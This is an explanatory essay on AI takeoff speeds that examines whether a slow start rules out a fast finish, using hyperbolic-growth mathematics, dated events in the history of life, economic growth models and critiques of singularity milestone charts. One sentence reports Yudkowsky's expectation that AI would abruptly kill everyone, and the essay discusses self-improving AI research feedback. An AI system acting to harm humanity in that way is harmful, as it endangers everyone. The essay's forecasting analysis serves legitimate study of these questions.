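# Does a slow start rule out a fast finish? Hyperbolic growth, the history of life and AI takeoff

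## What does it mean to say that a slow start rules out a fast finish?

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, so estimates of how long it would last are based partly on earlier major changes, such as the origins of complex cells, animals, farming and industry. Those changes were very unevenly spaced in time. Life consisted of small, simple cells for well over a billion years, while farming, factories and computers all appeared within the last twelve thousand years. People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from these dates.

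| Event | Approximate date (years ago) | Gap since the event above |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.5–4.2 billion | – |
| Cells with a nucleus | 1.7–1.8 billion | 1.7–2.5 billion years |
| Animals | 570–800 million | 0.9–1.2 billion years |
| Humans (*Homo sapiens*) | 300,000 | 570–800 million years |
| Farming | 10,000–12,000 | about 290,000 years |
| Industry | 250 | 10,000–12,000 years |
| Electronic computers | 80 | about 170 years |

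The dates in the upper rows have wide margins of error. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) finds abundant signs of life in rocks from 3.5 billion years ago onwards, but only tenuous ones in rocks 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old. The figure of 4.2 billion comes from a molecular clock, a method that infers the age of an ancestor from the genetic differences among its descendants, using fossils to calibrate the rate of change. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (Javaux, 2025) describes fossils of cells with a nucleus that are 1.73 to 1.78 billion years old. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) dates the last common ancestor of all such cells alive today to between 1.67 and 1.80 billion years ago, though some other clock studies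 give an older date.

The oldest unambiguous animal fossils date from about 574 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, use a molecular clock to argue that animals originated 700 to 800 million years ago. Carlisle and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, used the same kind of clock with different fossil calibrations and estimated 593 to 613 million years ago.

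None of this changes the broad pattern, in which the gap before computers is some ten million times shorter than the gap before cells with a nucleus. But the gaps do not shrink evenly. The second and third are each perhaps half to two-thirds as long as the one before, while the fourth is about two thousand times shorter than the third. The pattern also depends on which events the table includes. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* reports simple many-celled organisms from long before the first animals. If they were added, the early gaps would be about two billion years, then roughly a hundred million, then most of a billion.

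### Cells, takeoffs and two kinds of growth

The earliest living things were *prokaryotes*, cells without a nucleus. Bacteria and archaea are still prokaryotes. Archaea look much like bacteria but have a different ancestry and chemistry. *Eukaryotes*, which include animals, plants and fungi, keep their DNA inside a nucleus. Their cells also have an elaborate internal skeleton, a system of inner membranes and usually mitochondria, the compartments that supply energy. Eukaryotes descend from an archaeal cell that took in a bacterium, whose descendants became the mitochondria.

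A *major transition* is a change in how living things are organised, such as the origin of eukaryotes or of animals. The lower half of the table instead lists the origin of *Homo sapiens*, which is one species among millions, and of farming and industry, which changed what that species did without changing its cells. The column of dates therefore mixes changes in bodies with changes in behaviour and technique, which have no common unit of size.

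"Fast" and "slow" describe how long a takeoff takes, but the field doesn't use "slow" in its everyday sense. Astral Codex Ten's post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. People had previously called such a course slow. A takeoff can be gradual without taking long, and the post compares this one to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down.

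Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of fast takeoff, objected that this test doesn't capture his view at all, because he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. Measuring output and measuring AI's abilities could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same events.

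*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If that fraction is one half and the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that takes two and a half, and the total never exceeds twenty years, however many doublings follow. In the equation, the quantity becomes infinite at year twenty, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must have failed by that date. The textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses this kind of growth to illustrate a fast but continuous takeoff.

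Exponential and hyperbolic growth both look flat at first on an ordinary chart. An exponential curve looks flat because a fixed percentage of a small quantity is a small amount. Small yearly additions at the start are therefore no sign of acceleration, which would show up as a percentage growth rate that was low and later rose.

### Three inferences from the same dates

One could read the table as evidence that big changes take a long time, so the next one will too. If the length of each wait measures how difficult the change was, and AI far beyond human ability would be a change of comparable size, then such AI must be far off or unfold slowly.

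A well-known example of this reasoning is an editorial on the failure of flying machines that the *New York Times* published in October 1903. News Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) quotes its starting point, that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become fit for easy flight, and one with no wings ten thousand. The editors concluded that human flight was one to ten million years away, according to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks later. People retell the story because the forecast failed so badly, but one famous failure is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail. The example is useful mainly because it clearly shows the crucial step, which was to treat the time that natural selection needs as a guide to the time that engineers would need.

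A milder version is based on the pace within each upheaval rather than the wait before it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting, in 2008, that AI would resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries and each improvement opening the way to others. This version has the advantage of comparing durations, since takeoff is a duration. The gaps in the table are waits between one beginning and the next, so the table alone would mislead where a long wait ends in a quick change. For eukaryotes, the wait and the change may have been similar in length. Kay and colleagues estimate that the lineage of the host cell split from other archaea about three billion years ago, which leaves more than a billion years for the assembly of the complex cell.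 Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the merger itself could have raised mutation rates and so made the molecular clock overstate the time.

Other readers look at the trend and infer that, because the gaps between changes have been shrinking, the next one will be short. This inference needs a mechanism by which each change speeds up the next. For instance, farming supports more people, more people have more ideas, and some of those ideas raise harvests again. Without such a mechanism, the trend might be an accident of which events someone chose to list.

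Economists can partly avoid that problem by replacing the list of events with a measured quantity. Davidson, in a report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that growth rates have risen significantly over the past ten thousand years and over the past three hundred. David Roodman, in a study for the same organisation, took the series for gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) back to 10,000 BCE. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so output growth before then was mostly population growth, which makes it easier to estimate. Roodman acknowledges that the earliest figures are hypothetical. The series also covers only the bottom three rows of the table, so it cannot show that biology and the economy lie on one curve.

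One could also reject the table as evidence, on the grounds that the early gaps came from a different process and so are no evidence of later speed. Even within biology, the whole record may not reflect one process. The National Academy of Sciences' *Early Life* (1995) describes early microbes as evolving at "astonishingly slow rates" and reports the palaeontologist J. William Schopf's judgement that much of early evolution differed markedly from later evolution in both speed and manner. The difference between natural selection and human invention is larger still. A mutation spreads over generations through the descendants of the organism that carries it, whereas a farmer can copy a neighbour's plough in a season.

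This view conflicts with both of the others, because if the billion-year waits are not evidence about AI, they can neither support a forecast of slow change nor serve as the long flat beginning of an accelerating curve. It also has weaker and stronger versions. One can discard the biological rows, keep the economic ones, and still argue for acceleration from the last ten thousand years. Or one can discard everything, on the ground that no past event resembles the arrival of AI that can do what people do. Ege Erdil's essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* argues against this last position. Erdil grants that there is no earlier case to count from but argues that separate pieces of information, such as growth records and current spending on AI, can together narrow the range of answers.

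### Date, top speed and occurrence

The numerical example of hyperbolic growth above starts slowly and finishes fast, so a slow start does not logically rule out a fast finish. A claim that it does must rely on facts about the particular process. The claim also leaves open what the slow start limits. It might be when a fast phase begins, the highest speed that phase reaches, or whether there is a fast phase at all.

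A later start in itself changes only the date of a fast phase, not its speed. If life followed exactly the same course on two planets but began a billion years later on one of them, every event there, including any fast phase, would also come a billion years later. Estimating the date in our own case requires the present size of the process, its present growth rate and some account of how the rate responds to size. The length of the early period helps only so far as it improves that account.

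A process's top speed depends on what limits it when it is running fastest. Natural selection is limited partly by the time between generations, and human research partly by the years it takes to train a researcher. Erdil argues that AI would move faster because more processors can speed up a deep-learning system, whereas no amount of money can make the mathematician Terence Tao's brain run twice as fast. A commenter on the essay replied with Amdahl's law, which holds that extra processors speed up only the part of a computation that can run in parallel. Erdil accepted the law but answered that researchers had already replaced some designs with others that divide more easily among processors. Whoever is right, the relevant evidence comes from engineering and from how long experiments and chip factories take. Fossil dates would be relevant only if the bottleneck that slowed early evolution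 still applied.

A slow start can still be evidence of a slower finish, depending on why it was slow. Erdil distinguishes the hyperbolic equation's rate parameter, which sets how fast the whole process runs, from its exponent, which sets how strongly growth speeds up with size. If human history had run a thousand times faster, the exponent and the shape of the curve would be the same, but every stage would have taken a thousandth of the time. So growth may be slow at first because the rate parameter is low, in which case the finish will be slower too, or because the process is still small, in which case the finish may still be fast.

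Whether a fast phase happens at all often depends on whether a process crosses a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of nuclear fission. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one further neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. A small difference in that average can decide the outcome. After a thousand rounds, an average of 0.99 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the original number of neutrons, while an average of 1.01 gives about twenty thousand times as many. For AI, the comparable question is whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier by enough to keep the process accelerating. Present returns to research are much more direct evidence on this than the age of the first eukaryote.

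Long waits are a different kind of evidence about whether a later stage will happen at all. A wait of two billion years might mean that progress was steady but slow, or that the next change depended on a rare accident that could easily never have happened. If it depended on such an accident, an early stage gives no assurance that a later one will follow. The economic record raises a similar doubt on a much smaller scale. Davidson's report also notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The growth rate may have reached a ceiling, or the process may still be below its threshold, and we can't tell which from the growth figures alone.

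## How far can an early growth rate limit a later one?

If a process follows a single hyperbolic law throughout, its early growth rate puts no upper limit on its later ones. In practice, nobody knows the law's two parameters in advance, so a slow start matters mainly as evidence about their values.

### The equation and the time remaining

Let y be the size of the process, for instance the yearly output of the world economy. Under hyperbolic growth

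dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where dy/dt is the amount added per unit of time, s is the rate parameter and B is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g:

g = s·y^B

If B is zero, g equals s at every size and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. If B is 0.5, the size has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles.

A positive B means the parts of the system help one another grow. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues explained this in 1960, when they fitted the equation to world population. Two populations that each grow at 2% a year also grow at 2% taken together, so exponential growth requires no contact between the parts, but hyperbolic growth does. With B = 0.5, two equal and isolated populations would each grow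 about 41% faster after they met, because each could copy the other's innovations.

To solve the equation, it helps to follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Substituting s·y^(1+B) for dy/dt cancels every power of y and leaves −s·B, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount in every unit of time. If y starts at y₀, then after time t

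y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t, and therefore y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date. When y^(−B) reaches zero, y is infinite, and that date is the finite-time singularity. It comes after a time of y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Since the growth rate at the start is g = s·y₀^B, the time remaining is simply

T = 1/(B·g)

The formula also holds at every later moment, with the growth rate of that moment as g.

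The time remaining is proportional to y^(−B), so each doubling of y multiplies that time by 2^(−B). The length of a doubling is the difference between the time remaining at its start and at its end, so each doubling also takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. In the earlier example, where doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half, B is 1. With B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

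Suppose a process grows at 0.1% a year and has B = 0.5. The time remaining is 1/(0.5 × 0.001), or 2,000 years. The first doubling takes about 586 years, and the next three take 414, 293 and 207 years. At a constant 0.1%, every doubling would take 693 years.

If growth is 3% a year, roughly the present rate for the world economy, and B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate from the economic record, the singularity is about 61 years away and the next three doublings take about 19, 13 and 9 years. Roodman's median date is much sooner, 2047, because the fitted curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

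### Why a slow start does not cap the finish

The four processes in this table all start at the same size and grow at 0.1% a year at first. They differ only in B.

| B | First doubling (years) | Time to grow 10,000-fold (years) | Yearly growth rate at that size | Time to singularity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 693 | 9,210 | 0.1% | never |
| 0.25 | 636 | 3,600 | 1% | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 586 | 1,980 | 10% | 2,000 |
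| 1 | 500 | just under 1,000 | 1,000% | 1,000 |

Two quantities with identical starts can have growth rates that differ by a factor of 10,000 by the time each has grown 10,000-fold. We can therefore infer almost nothing about later growth rates from the starting rate alone.

A slow start does delay fast growth. If the process with B = 0.5 starts at one ten-thousandth of the size, it initially grows at only 0.001% a year, and the singularity is 200,000 years away instead of 2,000. After 198,000 years it reaches the size at which the original process began, and then it passes through the same stages at the same speeds, because the growth rate depends only on the current size.

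A low rate parameter can produce an equally slow start. If the original process had kept its size but had an s one hundred times smaller, it too would grow at 0.001% a year and have 200,000 years to go. At any given absolute size, it would grow a hundred times more slowly than the original. But relative to its own starting size, it would follow exactly the same curve as the process that started small, so a growth record alone can't show whether a slow start came from a small size or a low rate parameter. Telling them apart requires a second process whose size is measured in the same units.

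If the present size and both parameters are known, the past adds nothing to the forecast. This is also true in Roodman's version of the equation, which includes random shocks. In one of the fitted models, an economy the size it was a million years ago has a 97.8% chance of never exploding, while an economy the size it was in 2019 has practically no chance of avoiding it. The two calculations use the same parameters and differ only in starting size.

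Roodman's equation also allows for losses, such as knowledge that people forget. If losses take a fixed percentage d each year, the growth rate becomes s·y^B − d. Below a certain size, losses exceed gains and the process shrinks, while above that size it eventually explodes. A process just above that size starts very slowly, and the simple formula then overstates the wait. Suppose that B is 0.5, gains are 0.1% a year and losses are 0.09%. Net growth is 0.01% a year, for which the simple formula gives a wait of 20,000 years. Roodman's solution of the equation gives about 5,100 years, because a modest rise in gains multiplies the small difference between gains and losses.

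In a larger model with separate equations for technology, capital, population and human capital, Roodman ran two simulations whose starting values differed by about a third of one percent. One economy never escaped poverty, while the other stayed close to stagnation for a long time before its growth exploded around the model's year 1800. Near such a threshold, an early growth rate is a poor guide to whether growth will explode, or when.

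### Why B has no unit of time

The value of s depends on the unit of time, since dy/dt is an amount per unit of time. Switching from years to seconds divides s by about 32 million but leaves B unchanged, because B is an exponent and has no units. For the same reason, speeding up human history a thousandfold would change s but not B.

Because B has no time unit, Erdil suggests that it might be the same for many systems that improve themselves, even if some run far faster than others. That is possible, but B describes how strongly size feeds back into growth, and there is no general reason for that feedback to be equally strong in a population of animals, an economy and a research laboratory.

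B also depends on how one measures size. Suppose one researcher records y and another records its square. The second series grows at twice the percentage rate of the first, but its B is half as large. The product B·g is the same for both, so both researchers calculate the same date for the singularity. More generally, two measures have their singularities on the same date if each grows without limit whenever the other does (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Values of B from different fields are comparable only if the measures of size are comparable too, and it is hard to say what that would mean for cells and economies.

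### What the past reveals about B

Past growth is the main evidence for the parameters, although it adds nothing once they are known. Determining B requires growth rates at two sizes. If a process grew at 0.1% a year at size 1 and at 1% at size 100, B must be 0.5, because 100^0.5 is 10. A long slow period helps to estimate B because it supplies growth rates at very small sizes.

The absence of an explosion so far is further evidence. Erdil assumes that the world economy was growing at 0.1% a year around 1 CE. The formula then puts the singularity 1,000/B years later, which is around 1000 CE if B = 1 and around 500 CE if B = 2. Erdil concludes that B is unlikely to exceed 1, even allowing for some randomness. If the law held exactly, B could not exceed about 0.49, because B = 0.5 would have produced a singularity in about 2001.

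This argument puts an upper limit on the product of B and the early growth rate. If the economy of 1 CE was growing at 0.05% a year, B could be as high as 0.99 without a singularity by now. If it was growing at 0.2%, B could be no higher than about 0.25. A slower start therefore allows stronger acceleration, so the slowness of ancient growth and the absence of an explosion so far partly offset each other as reasons to expect a slow future.

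Early observations alone provide very little information about B. Whatever its value, the growth rate rises by only 11% over the first tenth of the time remaining, because the rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. In the 2,000-year example, growth rises from 0.1% to 0.111% a year over two centuries, and the process becomes 23.5% larger. Exponential growth at 0.1% would make it 22.1% larger. An exponential curve with a slightly higher rate would match both the first and the last observation, and would be wrong by less than 0.3% in between.

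Historical data are nowhere near that accurate. Roodman's margins of error for world population, taken from a database built for climate research, are 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Even with perfect data, the acceleration would take a long time to become obvious. The growth rate in the example reaches 0.2% after 1,000 years and 1% after 1,800, and passes 10% only in the last twenty years.

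The Slate Star Codex post *1960* is more optimistic about early data. It plots the doubling time of the world economy against the date, finds a nearly straight line pointing to the early 21st century, and argues that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman could have predicted that date from the data of their own time. But the chart's date axis is logarithmic and counts years back from 2020, which already builds in a date close to the apparent singularity. Counting back from 2500 instead would put a point from 1000 BCE only 16% further away, but a point from 1960 nine times as far away. The ancient points alone therefore can't show which year to count from.

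The post adds that plotting doubling time against the size of the economy gives a similar pattern and can be done without a date. But an ancient forecaster would still have had to estimate B from a few uncertain figures. When Roodman repeatedly fitted the model using only the data before each date, the fit often failed to converge for the earliest periods and became stable only around 1500. The predicted date is also sensitive to small errors in the inputs. A Roman who put growth between 0.07% and 0.15% a year, and B between 0.4 and 0.6, would have dated the singularity anywhere from about 1100 to 3600.

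### When the law changes

Any extrapolation from the equation assumes that s and B stay constant. If s rises tenfold, the growth rate immediately rises tenfold and the time remaining falls to a tenth. In the 2,000-year example, this change at year 1,000 would raise growth from 0.2% to 2% and bring the singularity forward to year 1,100. No one could have predicted the change from the growth rates of the first thousand years. A fall in s would slow growth just as abruptly.

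A change in B can be much harder to notice. Suppose that growth is 3% a year and B drops from 0.55 to 0.1, with no sudden change in the growth rate. The time remaining rises from 61 years to 333. A year later, growth would be 3.01% instead of 3.05%, a difference far smaller than ordinary year-to-year variation. If B fell to zero, growth would stay at 3% indefinitely, and if B became negative, growth would slow as the process got larger.

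A change does become visible over several doublings, because under a fixed law with positive B each doubling must be shorter than the last, apart from random shocks. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on estimates that the economist Brad DeLong compiled, lists the successive doubling times of world output since the start of the Common Era. They fall from 1,000 years to 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975. On average, each took about 55% as long as the one before, which implies a B of roughly 0.87. Had that pattern continued after 1975, the singularity would have come in about 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

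The longer doublings are good evidence that output stopped following the earlier curve, but they don't show which parameter changed or whether the change is permanent. The choice of period also matters. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that one growth model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if researchers estimate a key parameter from more recent data.

Growth can also slow because the process approaches a ceiling. Ord represents this by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all growth. In a simple version, the growth rate is s·y^B multiplied by (1 − y/K), where K is the largest size the process can reach. With B = 0.5, the growth rate rises until y is a third of K and then falls. For the process that started at size 1 with growth of 0.1% a year, a ceiling of 10,000 gives a top growth rate of about 3.8% a year, and a ceiling of one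 million gives about 38%.

The starting size doesn't appear in that calculation, provided the process starts well below the ceiling. The top speed depends on s, B and K. K is the hardest of the three to estimate from early growth, because when y is a thousandth of K, the ceiling reduces the growth rate by only one part in a thousand.

### Acceleration without a singularity

Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity. Ord gives the example

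dy/dt = k·y·ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant. The growth rate is now k·ln y, so each doubling of size adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The result is a *double exponential*, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals.

Ord tests whether an equation leads to a singularity by adding up the time the process needs for each small gain in size. If the total time to grow to infinite size is finite, there is a singularity. For the hyperbolic equation, the total is y₀^(−B)/(s·B), as derived above. For the double exponential, the total is infinite, so the process eventually exceeds any finite size but never reaches infinity.

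Hyperbolic and double exponential growth can look alike for a long time. The 2,000-year hyperbolic example starts at 0.1% a year and grows at 0.133% after 500 years. A double exponential that starts at the same rate, and whose growth rate doubles every thousand years, grows at 0.141% by then. After 1,000 years, both grow at 0.2%. By year 1,900, the hyperbolic process grows at 2% and the double exponential at 0.37%. At year 2,000, the hyperbolic equation gives an infinite value, while the double exponential grows at 0.4%. The double exponential also becomes fast eventually, growing at about 100% a year after 10,000 years.

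Rising growth rates therefore do not establish that a singularity lies ahead. Ord points out that a measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would outpace every exponential and still have no singularity. Measurements over a limited range of sizes provide some evidence about whether an explosion will happen, but they cannot confirm it or rule it out without a strong assumption about the form of the equation, because the outcome depends on growth at sizes that nobody has yet observed.

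This is why economists have reached different answers from similar starting points. As Roodman recounts, Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology produces double exponentials. Michael Kremer adapted the model in 1993, using a more conventional form for production, and a singularity became possible again. Both models rest on feedback between population and technology, and the exact form of that feedback determines whether they have a singularity. That form is difficult to recover from rough historical data.

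Ord considers double exponentials a narrow special case when growth is continuous. They become much more common once one allows for the time each round of improvement takes. For example, if each round takes a year and adds the square of the current size, a process that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The continuous version of this rule, with B = 1, has a singularity, but the yearly version does not, because any number of years contains only finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount. Roodman likewise describes the singularity in economic models as partly an artefact of treating investment and invention as continuous and instantly effective.

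If growth comes in separate rounds, a singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink quickly enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, since their total length has no limit. Ord cites a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which the rounds do shrink quickly enough. In this model, computers do the research that doubles computing speed, so each doubling halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

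Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds could become arbitrarily short. If they reach a minimum length and each round still adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, and possibly very fast. If each round adds 10%, a minimum of one year means growth of 10% a year, while a minimum of one month means the process more than triples every year. The process could have grown negligibly for a million years before reaching either rate.

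## Has the history of life accelerated?

Several writers have argued that biology and human history lie on one accelerating curve. Cells and societies have no common unit of size, so most of these writers have counted major events and treated the number per year as the speed of evolution. Others have measured something narrower, such as genome size, and found less dramatic results.

### Milestone lists and the dates they give

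The French philosopher François Meyer proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration in 1947, and in 1974 he was still describing the upheavals of the time as "the crest of a wave issuing from the origin of life". According to Roodman, Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of surges in development at four dates, 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking in that ratio, the dates would converge around 2190. Moving the third date from 1100 to 1200 would make them converge more than a century earlier, around 2080. Roodman dismisses Meyer's explanation, a loose analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as pseudoscience.

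The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", in a 2001 essay and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line from the early universe to the late twentieth century. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, could not trace the source of one version of the chart. Another version uses 27 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis took from encyclopaedias, a museum timeline, popular science books and correspondence with a Nobel laureate. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) explains that most of the dates are averages over clusters of events. The list therefore puts the asteroid that killed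 the dinosaurs 54.6 million years ago instead of 66 million.

Kurzweil's well-known date of 2045 doesn't come from this chart. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* attributes it to Kurzweil's compilation of technological trends. Kurzweil also called the acceleration exponential, which Korotayev shows to be wrong for Modis's dates. An exponential curve accounts for about 28% of the variation in the pace of milestones, and a hyperbola for 99.9%. The fitted hyperbola is

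y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year and y is the number of milestones per year. Two hundred years before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone per century. Two thousand years before, it gives one per millennium, and two billion years before, one per billion years.

At about the same time as Modis, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of twenty transitions, mostly from Russian works on palaeontology and archaeology. It runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev's fit to Panov's list is almost the same, 1.886/(2027 − t). Others have fitted the same two lists and got different dates.

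| List | Fitted by | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, 27 milestones | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis, 27 milestones | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 (± 18 years) |
| Panov, 20 transitions | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov, 20 transitions | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov, 20 transitions | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 (± 3 years) |

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) made their curve pass through the last observed rate on each list, and they warn that the resulting singularity date depends strongly on where the list ends. They also ran a version of the model in which milestones arrive one at a time. That version puts the next two milestones in about 2045 and 2065, and no singularity occurs at the predicted date.

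Most of the people who compiled and fitted these lists don't expect an explosion. Modis and Korotayev both interpret the singularity date as roughly when acceleration gives way to slowing. Korotayev's main reason is that world population followed a very similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then fell below it. Modis (2012) pointed out that continued acceleration would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later reported that milestones had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 under the accelerating trend, and that none had appeared. But someone else could nominate the iPhone (2007) and the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models (2017). The prediction can't be scored because nobody had fixed in advance what would count as a milestone.

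### How selection can produce the curve

Bellina and colleagues suggest that the pace accelerates because new things arise by combining existing ones, so each addition greatly increases the number of possible combinations. In their model, every milestone multiplies the pace by a fixed factor, which they estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. They also correct a common comparison with population, whose size follows a hyperbola, whereas only the rate of milestones does. The total number of milestones rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold reduction in the time remaining.

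The way people choose events could easily produce that pattern. Even if notable events had happened at a steady rate of one per century for a billion years, an author who picked three from each tenfold span of time before the present would still get it.

| Years before the present | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 90 | 3 | 3,000 years |
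| 10,000 to 100,000 | 900 | 3 | 30,000 years |
| 1 million to 10 million | 90,000 | 3 | 3 million years |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 9 million | 3 | 300 million years |

The list appears to show a hundred-thousandfold acceleration from the bottom row to the top, although the true pace never changed. The list would look the same if the true pace had been falling, as long as every span contained at least three events to choose from.

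If each tenfold span of time contains three events, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each event is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as old as the next. The gap after an event of age T is then T × (1 − 1/2.15), or 0.54T, and the rate is 1/(0.54T), or about 1.9/T. This is a hyperbola with its singularity at the present, and it is very close to the published fits. Modis's list has 26 gaps in about eight and a half tenfold spans before 2029. Perfectly even spacing of that many events gives a numerator of 1.9, compared with the 2.054 that Korotayev found. For Panov's sparser list, even spacing gives 1.6, compared with a fitted value of 1.886.

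The near-perfect fit adds little evidence, because the gap after an event is part of the time between that event and the present, so the two have to rise together. Logarithmic axes spanning more than eight powers of ten also hide a lot of scatter. If each gap were a random fraction of the time left until the present, between 10% and 90%, the hyperbola would still account for about 99% of the variation.

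The blog The Technium similarly objects that any graph like Kurzweil's will show a singularity at time zero, which is always "now". Kevin Drum, a writer for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the chart's line to the present. The gap after each milestone is about half the time from that milestone to the present, so the extended line implies milestones two weeks apart a month ago and half a day apart yesterday. Kurzweil replied, in an email printed in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), that one cannot validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. That is a reasonable defence of his other forecasts, which rest on trends in computing, but it rules out using the milestone chart as a forecast.

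Modis's list suggests that he chose events in roughly equal numbers per tenfold span, though none of this proves that he or Panov did. One entry covers the first eukaryotes, the invention of sex, oxygen in the atmosphere and the start of plate tectonics, while the period from 325,000 to 19,200 years ago has five entries, including separate ones for the taming of fire and techniques of starting it. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, goes further and fixes the spacing before choosing the events. It places historical revolutions at 512 human lifetimes before about 2040, then at 256, and so on by halves, and allows each date an error of about 10%. With lifetimes of 80 years, any event within a window of about eight thousand years could count as the first revolution.

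Modis, who supplied the data for one version of the chart, later criticized it. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accuses Kurzweil and like-minded writers of neglecting to verify data and estimate uncertainties. Korotayev admits he once had serious doubts of the same kind about the choice and dating of events on both lists. He changed his mind because the curves fitted to the two lists are nearly identical, even though the lists have so little in common. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, shared no sources, and gave only one entry, the origin of life, more or less the same name and date.

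This reply rules out copying, but not a shared habit of picking a few events from every tenfold span of time. Two people with that habit would get the same curve from different events, and the small overlap between the two lists is what we would expect if many events could have filled each place. To answer the objection, someone would have to set a standard of importance without looking at dates, then apply it equally to microbes and machines.

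The objection has limits too. If 27 events were picked at random from a steady four-billion-year process, they would be about 150 million years apart on average, and most such lists would include nothing from the last ten million years. Either recent events really were more frequent or the list includes too many of them, and a straight line is consistent with both. It is also hard to believe that any 10,000-year stretch of the age of microbes changed the Earth as much as farming and industry have. But that is evidence only that human history is faster than biology, and a single sudden change of pace would explain this as well as a smooth curve through both.

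### Genome size and marine diversity

Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev (2019), in *Relationship between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity*, measured the amount of DNA in a genome instead of counting events. Total DNA is a poor guide to complexity, because genomes carry varying amounts of DNA with no known function, and some single-celled organisms have more DNA than any animal. They therefore used the smallest known genome in each group, leaving out parasites and symbionts that live inside other cells and rely on their hosts' genes. They compared nine nested groups, from all living things through eukaryotes, animals and vertebrates to primates. The doubling times below follow from their figures.

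| Stage | Dates (million years ago) | Smallest genome (million base pairs) | Average doubling time (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life to eukaryotes | 4,000–2,000 | 1.3 to 9.2 | 710 |
| Eukaryotes to animals | 2,000–1,250 | 9.2 to 19.6 | 690 |
| Animals to chordates | 1,250–575 | 19.6 to 68.6 | 370 |
| Chordates to tetrapods | 575–375 | 68.6 to 931 | 50 |
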